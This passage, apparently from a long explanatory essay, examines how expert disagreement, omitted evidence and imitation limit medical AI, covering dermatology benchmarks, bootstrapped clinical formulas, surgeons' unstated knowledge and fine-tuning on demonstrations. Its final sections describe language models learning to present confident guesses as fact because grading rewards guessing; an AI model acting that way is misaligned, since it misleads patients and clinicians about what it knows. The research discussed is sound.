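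Some of these groups are small. For enlarged hearts, the team also reports F1, a score that combines the share of real cases found with the share of reported cases that are real. Gemini 3 almost matched the radiologists on F1 overall (0.66 against 0.68) but scored half as high as they did on the unanimous X-rays (0.35 against 0.70). Only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few different answers would have changed the result considerably.

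When agreement is 60%, a model that has learned which answer experts usually choose can be more than 60% accurate, as the 68% above shows. The team also argues that any classifier's expected accuracy would be 60%, but that holds for a system that answers like one more randomly chosen expert. The team cites a study in which models outscored humans on material with low agreement and suggests that chance could explain such results, but a model that picks popular answers would also produce them.

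### Models against individual dermatologists

A fair comparison should hold the model and the dermatologist to the same standard. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) used 78 cases that had each been diagnosed by three dermatologists. For each case, they combined two dermatologists' lists of diagnoses, then scored the third dermatologist and each model against the combined list. They allowed a model only as many diagnoses as the third dermatologist had given. Leaving out each dermatologist in turn made 234 comparisons. The three models were low- to mid-priced general-purpose systems, and the results below are for photographs without any patient history.

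| Test of agreement with the other two dermatologists | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis is on either one's list | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First diagnosis is on either one's list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis is on both lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First diagnosis tops the combined list | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

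On the strictest test, Gemini 3 Flash's lead of half a point amounts to one comparison out of 234. Even if the comparisons were independent, the margin of error on each figure would be about six points either way. They are not independent, because each patient appears three times. The dermatologists matched their colleagues' top choice less than a third of the time, so a tie on this test is weak evidence of equal skill. Gemini trailed by six points on the loosest test, but the margin of error is too wide to establish that gap either.

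The sample is small because of how the SCIN data set stores its labels. The public release runs the three dermatologists' diagnoses together in one list without saying who gave which. Dolphin and Knowles had to infer where each person's list began from the confidence ratings. Each dermatologist listed diagnoses in descending order of confidence, so a rise in confidence marked the start of the next person's list. This worked for only 78 of 318 suitable cases, and those were harder than the rest. The scoring also marked Claude down for precise wording that did not match any of the data set's categories, which the researchers estimate lowered its score on the strictest test by about five points.

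The models' confidence scores did little to identify disputed cases. On the 318 cases, their average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and it hardly varied. Its correlation with the dermatologists' confidence was 0.18 for Claude and below 0.1 for the other two. A clinic that referred patients to a human only when the model's confidence was low would fail to refer many patients whose cases dermatologists found difficult.

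The choice of dermatologist also affects the verdict. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study of 652 physicians and 1,117 standardised cases, in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than experts. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), apparently reporting on the same study, adds that the AI did well at separating benign from malignant lesions because it correctly cleared 94% to 97% of the benign ones. The clinicians accepted more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, and this caution looks like a lack of skill when a score gives both kinds of error equal weight.

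### Metrics that use every vote

Splitting results by agreement requires enough cases at each level. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, instead count each case as partly positive and partly negative. If six experts out of ten see a disease, the case counts as 0.6 of a diseased case and 0.4 of a healthy one. Their soft version of the AUC is

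Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (n⁺n⁻), summed over every pair in which the model ranks case j above case i,

where pᵢ is the share of experts who see disease in case i, n⁺ is the sum of these shares, and n⁻ is the sum of 1 − pᵢ.

Suppose four cases have shares of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and three models rank them differently.

| Order, from most to least suspicious | AUC with majority labels | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|
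| 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.6, 1, 0.4, 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The best possible soft score here is 0.84, because disagreement again limits it. Swapping the two disputed cases lowers the score by 0.25 with majority labels but by only 0.05 on the soft measure. Ranking a disputed case above a unanimous one doesn't change the score with majority labels, because both count simply as diseased, but it lowers the soft score by 0.10.

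Lionetti and colleagues compared four image networks on nine tasks and found that soft scores often changed which network ranked first. VGG-16, an old design, ranked first on several tasks. Rankings based on soft scores were also more consistent when the researchers resampled the annotations. The skin labels in these tests came from students who rated features such as a lesion's asymmetry, so the experiment shows more about the metric than about disagreement among dermatologists.

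*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) explains why majority labels can make rankings of systems unstable. If a label depends on a single vote, removing one labeller can reverse it. When two systems have similar scores, a few such reversals can change their order. The paper's method estimates each labeller's reliability and gives partial credit on disputed items.

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, weight each error by how decisively people voted. On a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, one classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error of 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided the labellers. They suggest the same approach for medical screening, where it needs more care. The six dermatologists in the first example were divided between a harmless growth and a cancer, so weighting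 by votes would make a missed melanoma in that patient count for little.

### What a biopsy can settle

All these methods treat the experts' votes as the best available evidence. One objection is that a patient has a particular condition whatever the experts think, and a biopsy or a few months of follow-up will often reveal it. If the biopsy shows X, a model that predicted X was right, and the 60% ceiling no longer applies. Rikhye and colleagues note that dermatologists facing an ambiguous case ask further questions, examine the patient again or take a biopsy. The study's data did not record these steps, so the researchers could not tell which disagreements more evidence would have resolved.

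Some disputes probably arise because the image contains too little evidence. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on magnified skin photographs from the public ISIC 2019 collection and selected images that all five misclassified. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference labels, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.61 on the images the networks got right and 0.08 on those they got wrong.

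Wrong reference labels could explain part of that fall, since the team chose the difficult images because the networks contradicted their labels. But the dermatologists' agreement with one another also fell, from 0.456 to 0.275. Wrong labels should not have affected that agreement, so the drop suggests that many of the images were ambiguous. The researchers name poor image quality as a primary cause, but the dermatologists had trouble with blur or low quality in only 18 of the 270 images.

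Pathologists also disagree when they examine biopsies under a microscope. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals in which agreement between observers averaged a kappa of about 0.5. For a yes/no question with both answers equally common, that would mean two pathologists agree 75% of the time. A biopsy label can still be much better than a guess from a photograph, because the pathologist has evidence that the photograph lacks. But if a developer records one pathologist's answer as the truth, the label again leaves out any disagreement between experts.

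Few records show how often this matters. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested models on ISIC 2019 with nine simulated dermatologists per image, because no public study had recorded how real ones read each image. The simulation gave every image of the same condition the same pattern of disagreement, however clear or blurred the image was. Cino and colleagues have since released their data, but their six dermatologists read only 270 of ISIC 2019's roughly 25,000 images. Biopsies would not supply the missing evidence for most rashes, since doctors tend to take them when they suspect something serious or cannot decide. Follow-up could help with the rest, but a rash that clears up after treatment may have been any of several conditions that respond to the same cream.

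## Formulas that predict better than the experts they copy

When a later diagnosis or outcome shows the right answer, researchers can test whether an expert's judgement was more accurate than a simplified copy of it. Psychologists began running such tests in the 1960s. Their copies were formulas far simpler than a neural network, and they were often more accurate than the experts. These results are the best evidence that a record of expert judgement can improve by losing detail.

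### Twenty-nine psychologists and their formulas

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist read the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. A profile consisted of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, which the ratings could be checked against.

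For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁,

where the x's are the patient's scores. He chose the weights b to match that psychologist's own ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses. The formula was a crude copy because it could only add up scores, whereas the psychologists believed that the pattern among the scores mattered. Researchers call this method bootstrapping, though it has nothing to do with the statistical technique of that name.

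The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they copied, mostly by small margins. The advantage also held for patients who were not used to build the formulas. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time. The results varied between hospitals. At one, all 29 formulas were more accurate, while at another the typical psychologist's correlation was 0.20 and the typical formula's was 0.13.

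Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction lead him to rate the same profile differently from one day to the next. The formula keeps his policy, meaning the weight he usually gives each score, and applies it the same way every time. Random inconsistency can only reduce accuracy, so removing it helps.

Averaging several people's ratings also removes random error. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, better than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33.

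### Choosing graduate students

Robyn Dawes found the same pattern in a 1971 study of admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. Teaching staff rated 111 graduate students in 1969, one to five years after their admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated at 0.19 with these later ratings. A formula that copied the committee, using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college, correlated at 0.25.

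This is weaker evidence than Goldberg's. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could calculate the committee's correlation of 0.19 from only 23 students. The 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. The sample also included only students the committee had admitted, which probably made its judgement look worse by removing the applicants it had thought weakest.

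Dawes later questioned how much of the expert's policy these formulas needed. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared formulas copied from experts with 10,000 formulas whose weights were random, except that each variable counted in the sensible direction. He also tried giving every variable the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the true answer.

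| Task | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

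The copied weights were clearly better than random ones only in the ellipse task. In the other tasks, people may have needed to supply little more than a choice of relevant facts and the direction in which each one counts. Dawes concluded that experts are good at deciding what information to look for and at coding it, but bad at combining the information.

He cites a study in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, coding several features of each biopsy and then rating its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but the features did once a researcher fitted a formula to survival times. A formula fitted to the pathologists' overall ratings would not have helped. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) puts that formula's advantage over the pathologists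 at −0.01. A data set that stored only the overall ratings would have lost the features that predicted survival.

### Measuring what the formula misses

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a model of judgement in which, as the Brunswik Society (2025) explains, the available clues act like a lens through which a person views something she cannot observe directly. Other researchers later expressed the model as an equation. It involves two linear formulas that use the same recorded clues, one fitted to the true outcomes and the other to the expert's judgements:

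r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcome formula's predictions and the outcomes. It shows how predictable the outcomes are from the clues.
- Rs is the correlation between the expert's formula and her actual judgements. Researchers usually read it as her consistency.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and shows how well her policy matches the best one.
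- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if, when she departs from her usual policy, she tends to do so in the right direction.

The copied formula has an accuracy of G·Re. The expert's first term is the same quantity multiplied by Rs, so her inconsistency lowers her accuracy by G·Re·(1 − Rs). Her second term reflects valid knowledge that the formula misses, such as the meaning of an unusual combination of scores or a clue that nobody recorded. C is therefore close to a direct measure of what is lost in the copy.

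Suppose Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.75 and G is 0.9. The formula's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If C is 0, the expert's accuracy is 0.63 × 0.75, or about 0.47. The two square roots multiply to 0.472, so each 0.1 of C adds about 0.047 to her accuracy. The gap is 0.158, so she beats the formula only if C is above 0.158 / 0.472, or about 0.33.

In general, the expert wins when

C > G·Re / √(1 − Re²) × √((1 − Rs) / (1 + Rs)).

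If her consistency in the example rose from 0.75 to 0.9, she would need a C of only about 0.20. She would need a higher C if the outcome were more predictable, because there would be less left for her extra knowledge to explain.

In Goldberg's averages (G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77, C = 0.08), replacing the typical psychologist with a formula gained about 0.07 by removing inconsistency and lost about 0.05 by discarding valid knowledge, which left a small net gain. When the judgements of all 29 psychologists were averaged, the gain was only about 0.04 and the loss was still 0.05, so the formula did slightly worse than the averaged judgements.

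### When the copy wins

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks. In the 2007 analysis, accuracy averaged 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the formulas that copied them. C averaged 0.05, with a median of 0.

| Tasks | Judges' accuracy | Formula's advantage | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice judges | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
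| Judges with some training | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Expert judges | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Clues supplied to the judge | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Clues the judge had to find or assess | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Field studies | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The low average for C is a poor guide to expert work. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises with novices, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed that C was 0 in the many experiments that did not report it. Experts had a C of 0.17, and their formulas were hardly more accurate than the experts themselves. With the experts' average values in the equation, a formula would gain about 0.09 from consistency and lose about 0.06 by leaving out valid knowledge, so by this measure much of what it drops from an expert's judgement is useful.

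Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, and concentrated on realistic decisions. The formula predicted better than the judges in 42 of their 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07. Its advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the 95% interval for experts (−0.07 to 0.10) includes zero. In four weather-forecasting tasks, the formulas and the forecasters were equally accurate. Kaufmann and Wittmann did not regard the gap between novices and experts as clear evidence that expertise matters, because the results varied too much.

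Whether the formula or the expert predicts better can also depend on how researchers prepare the clues. Dawes describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their formulas about 72%. Some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the formulas, 72% of the formulas predicted better than the officers they copied. One ratio alone, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

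### A broken leg and other facts outside the formula

Meehl, whose 1954 book started the debate over formulas and clinicians, also supplied a famous objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because the broken leg is decisive and broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them as a variable.

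An expert who can override a formula will improve on it only if she reliably recognises the cases it gets wrong. Suppose the formula makes correct yes/no predictions for 80% of patients, and she reverses its prediction for 10 out of 100. If she chose those 10 at random, she would correct about two errors and introduce about eight. To improve the results, she must choose patients for whom the formula is wrong more than half the time. In several early comparisons, clinicians had more information than the formula and still did no better, so people may see more exceptions than there are.

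The loss can still do harm when a formula predicts better than the expert. If the form has no box for a fact that is decisive for one patient in a thousand, leaving it out will barely change the formula's average accuracy but may seriously harm that patient. Training can add to the problem, because the expert's unusual label for that patient looks just like a mistake to anyone who has only the recorded clues.

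Many of the studies also gave experts only the numbers that went into the formula, so the experts had no chance to notice anything unusual. The radiologists compared with the mammogram tool were similarly limited when they worked without earlier films. Dawes claimed only that formulas predict better than experts when both use the same codable information. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the formula's advantage was half as large when judges had to find or assess the clues themselves, and C was about four times as high. They take this as a sign that the judges used information the researchers had not recorded.

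The outcomes in these studies were often crude as well. First-year grades are easy to collect, but an admissions committee may want someone who will do original research in twenty years. The committee's insight into originality would not raise C, because C measures only knowledge that helps predict the recorded outcome. Dawes accepted that the outcomes were short-term and shallow. He replied that distant outcomes are harder for everyone to predict, and that critics had had 25 years to produce a case in which better outcome measures favoured the experts. His reply puts the burden of proof on the critics, but it does not show whether experts or formulas would better predict original research.

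### Neural networks and noisy labellers

A neural network trained on an expert's labels also copies the expert, but it can do more than add up scores. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later analysis of Meehl's data, found that formulas that included the spread of a patient's scores fitted the psychologists' ratings better than linear formulas did. Some of what Goldberg's formulas treated as inconsistency was therefore systematic, and a flexible network could have learned it. But if it has too few examples, it can also memorise individual mistakes.

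With enough examples, a network can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose doctors mislabel 30% of retinal photographs at random, regardless of what they show. Among a thousand similar photographs of diseased eyes, about 700 will be labelled "diseased". The network learns to give such photographs a probability of disease of about 0.7, so it correctly classifies all of them as diseased. If it had only five such photographs, there would be about a 16% chance that most of their labels were wrong.

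Real doctors make many errors that a network could average out. The doctors in the retinal studies, for example, often disagreed with their own earlier grades. The networks that Krause and colleagues trained on ordinary grades apparently learned to find lesions that the majority vote missed, and the chest X-ray system tested by Agarwal and colleagues was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Neither result comes from a direct comparison between a network and the people who labelled its training data, so both are only indirect evidence that the networks surpassed those people.

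Averaging does not remove errors that labellers share. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warn that if judges have common misconceptions about a piece of information, a model of their decisions will also weight it wrongly. Suppose each doctor spots one kind of faint microaneurysm only 40% of the time. About 60% of the photographs that show one will be labelled "healthy", and a network that gives the more likely label will label them all healthy. Adding more photographs or doctors would make this answer more stable but would not correct it.

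The labels in this example still contain some useful information. The network would give these photographs a probability of disease of about 0.4. If doctors rarely raise false alarms, that is well above the figure for a healthy eye, so a clinic could catch these cases by lowering its threshold. If every doctor missed the lesion every time, the labels would contain no information about it, and lowering the threshold would not help.

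The knee X-ray case is close to this second situation. A network that copied the radiologists' severity grades perfectly would have accounted for no more of the racial gap in pain than the grades did. Pierson's network could account for more because it was trained on patients' own reports of pain.

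## Expert explanations and demonstrations as training examples

The psychologists in Goldberg's study recorded one number per patient. Developers of language models often ask experts for much more, such as a complete answer for a model to imitate (a demonstration) or an explanation of how they reached their answer. These can include the evidence and reasons that a rating leaves out. But experts mention only what occurs to them, and studies of surgeons suggest that this is often half or less of what a learner needs.

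### What surgeons leave out

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to trainees who only watched. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as they could. Each surgeon later described the procedure from memory. A researcher then used the films to question the surgeons about what they decided and why, in a kind of structured interview called cognitive task analysis. The team used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions (14 in some parts of the paper), then checked what the surgeons had taught against the list.

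| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

A surgeon who said only that the scope must now pass a certain bend in the bowel would get credit for mentioning the step but not for explaining it. One decision was how hard to push without causing harm, and a trainee who sees the surgeon stop pushing can't see why she stopped.

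All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues blame practice, which makes a skill automatic until the expert can no longer consciously access its parts.

Other operations gave similar results. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers the cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. Three surgeons who taught it left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on a list of 46 items, and explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. In later interviews they described 44% of the items unprompted and 66% with prompting. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged leg artery. Those who described it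 unaided omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The structured interview produced a much fuller account, but only one of the ten surgeons was interviewed this way.

In Collins's terms, the items that surgeons supplied when prompted were relational knowledge. Surgeons still left out a third of the cricothyrotomy list, though other surgeons had evidently stated those items in the interviews used to compile it. The lists could not include anything that no surgeon could put into words, so the studies probably underestimate how much is missing.

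Asking several experts helps only if they forget different things. If the colonoscopy surgeons had omitted steps independently of one another, at least one of them would have explained

1 − 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.74 = 74%

of the steps. The true figure is probably lower, because years of practice tend to make the same movements automatic for everyone.

The recovered knowledge seems to be useful. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to either an ordinary lesson on the cricothyrotomy or one built from interviews with six surgeons. On a practice model, the group given the interview-based lesson scored 17.75 out of 19, and the other group scored 15.14. The groups did not differ significantly on a test of what they could state about the procedure.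 Some of the gain may come from teaching to the test, because the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the lesson. The groups also had different instructors, which may have affected the scores.

Medical researchers have used these interviews widely. Swaby, Shu and colleagues found 80 studies that applied them to clinicians' decisions (*The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, 2022). But the interviews are slow. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on one procedure, and at that rate a thousand procedures would take 30,000 hours, which would bring back Quinlan's bottleneck.

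### Evidence that never reaches the page

Even an expert who could explain everything may have no reason to write down a fact that is already in front of her, and leaving it out affects what a model learns from her text.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on prompts paired with good answers, many of them written by experts. For a prompt x and an answer consisting of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

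−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the prompt and the tokens before it. As with soft labels, this trains the model to match how often experts write each continuation. Anything the experts knew but left out of the text has no place in the formula.

Suppose a hospital has 100 notes that describe patients identically except for the dose of a drug, which is 10 mg in 70 notes and 5 mg in the other 30. The doctors all followed the same rule, giving 10 mg if the patient's kidneys worked normally and 5 mg if they didn't. They read the kidney results on another screen, and none of the notes mention them.

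A model fine-tuned on these notes learns to write "10 mg" with probability 0.7 and "5 mg" with probability 0.3. Each note sounds sure of itself, because its author had the results, and so the model writes either dose in the same assured style. If it picks doses in these proportions, it will be wrong for

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

of new patients. If it always writes the likelier dose, it will be wrong for only 30%, but these will be all the patients with weak kidneys, who will each get double the right dose. A million more notes would only fix the figure of 0.7 more precisely.

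Any two of the doctors would have agreed about any patient, although the 70–30 split looks like disagreement among them. The same is true in Raghu and colleagues' case of identical-looking photographs.

The best response to a new patient is to ask for the kidney results, but the notes contain no example of this because the doctors already knew the results. Suppose an overdose does 10 units of harm, too small a dose does 1, and waiting for the results does 0.1. The average harm per patient is then 3.0 units if everyone gets 10 mg, 0.7 if everyone gets 5 mg, and 0.1 if the dose is chosen after asking for the results.

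A real model might still generate a question about the patient's kidneys, since its earlier training data may have included a pharmacology textbook that covers how the dose depends on them. But fine-tuning on the notes would make that question less likely. Training on transcripts of whole consultations, in which the doctor orders a blood test before prescribing, would teach the model the missing step.

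### A model's guess becomes its evidence

A guess about the dose can also distort what the model writes next. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain why with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box every time. A model learns from records of many games, which show which box she opened and what she found, but not what she knew beforehand.

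In those records, the expert always opens the box that contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, because each box held the prize half the time. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the real chance is one half.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. In the records, P(θ = a | a) = 1, because the prize's location determined the expert's choice. It did not determine the model's choice, so that choice says nothing about the location. Ortega and colleagues express this as

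P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½,

where do(a) means that the model set the action itself, without knowing θ. After the model also observes a result o, the mistaken belief and the correct one are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The mistake is the extra factor P(a | θ), which counts the model's own choice as a clue from somebody who knew the answer.

In the dosage example, every patient in the notes who received 10 mg had healthy kidneys. Suppose the notes then record a second drug that doctors give only to patients with healthy kidneys. After writing "10 mg", the model will continue as though the kidneys were healthy and prescribe the second drug too, although the chance that they are healthy is still 0.7. The two prescriptions appear to confirm each other, but both rest on the same unsupported guess.

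Feedback does not always correct an imitator that mistakes its own actions for expert evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. One arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulled the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. When the imitator pulls an arm and treats the pull as the expert's, its odds that this arm is better than any particular rival rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 3, which leaves them twice as high as before the pull.

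In one simulated run, the imitator counted its own pulls as evidence and pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, winning only five times. Under the same rule, it settled on the best arm in a second run and mostly on another wrong one in a third. In three runs where it did not count its own pulls, it tried more arms and came to favour the best one each time. Six runs are more an illustration than a test, but the arithmetic shows why the imitator gets stuck.

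Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". They propose letting the model act, then asking an expert who knows the hidden facts what she would have done at that point. The model learns from her answer, while its own action stays in the history. This method requires an expert to be available during training. Stored demonstrations alone, however many there are, cannot solve the problem in general without added assumptions about what was hidden.

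The problem is smaller if the text contains indirect evidence of the hidden facts. If patients with weak kidneys usually have other symptoms in their notes, the model can infer most of what the doctor knew. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many practical settings for this reason. Their example from language models is an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps insisting on cheeseburgers.

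### Demonstrations beyond what a model knows

An expert's demonstration may also include a general fact that the model has never learned. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that such demonstrations teach a model to guess. Fine-tuning rewards the model for giving the expert's answer whether or not it has learned the facts behind that answer, so it learns to answer either way. The expert can't easily avoid this, because she doesn't know which facts the model has learned.

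In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it more likely to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To measure what a Google model, PaLM 2-S, already knew, they put each question to it in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. If no answer to any of the ten prompts was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different kinds of fact and tested them on new questions.

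| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy, training stopped early | Accuracy, training completed | Accuracy on best-known facts, training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Likeliest answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Only sampled answers ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

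The model trained to completion on unknown facts learned the new answers, but doing so made it forget old ones. It got only 55.8% of the best-known facts right, those for which the original model's most likely answer had been right in every prompt.

The damage came late in training. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so when the researchers stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had picked up few of them. Removing the unknown facts then made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the unknown facts did clear harm. A formula fitted across all the mixtures summarises the pattern:

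accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × known − 8.3 × unknown,

where "known" and "unknown" are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned. With a half-and-half mixture, learning only the known half gives about 40.6%, while learning everything gives 36.4%.

Training a model on facts it sometimes got right worked better than training it only on the facts it knew best, mainly because it improved the model's answers to other questions of that kind. A developer who wants useful demonstrations therefore has to know something about both the model and the expert.

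These results fit Schulman's argument, but they don't show that learning to guess caused the loss of accuracy. Learning new facts could instead have damaged the model's memory of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two possible causes in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect in newer models. Accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unfamiliar facts. It did not fall when they left the unfamiliar facts out.

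Kaplan and colleagues next taught models invented facts, some about realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena, and others about random strings of characters. Facts about realistic names caused forgetting, which grew sharply with the number of facts, while even a million facts about random strings caused almost none. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, a model might make mistakes about Milan. If the models were simply learning to answer without grounds, both kinds of fact should have done equal harm. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar ones already stored.

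This is evidence against Schulman's explanation, but only for one kind of error. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model used to answer correctly. Schulman also worries about questions the model could never answer, where the honest reply is "I don't know". A model could retain every fact it had learned and still make up answers to those questions.

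Kaplan and colleagues also limited the forgetting by saving a copy of the model after brief training on known facts, then penalising later versions for drifting from that copy's output probabilities. This reduced the fall in accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 general instruction-following examples, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points using this method. The method would not help with the dosage notes, because a model that retains all its pharmacology still lacks the patient's kidney results.

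### Why grading encourages guesses

Tests can also reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most evaluations grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting doubt. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero, so a model that guesses when unsure ranks above an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt.

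Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The model that writes "10 mg" with a 0.7 chance of being right would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points, and would do better to say that it needs the kidney results. Under ordinary marking it would have earned 0.7.

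Setting the threshold still means deciding how bad an error is, and a doctor would set it differently for a painkiller than for a chemotherapy drug. The rule gives the model a reason to admit when it lacks evidence, which the demonstrations trained it not to do, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

### Getting the reasoning onto the page

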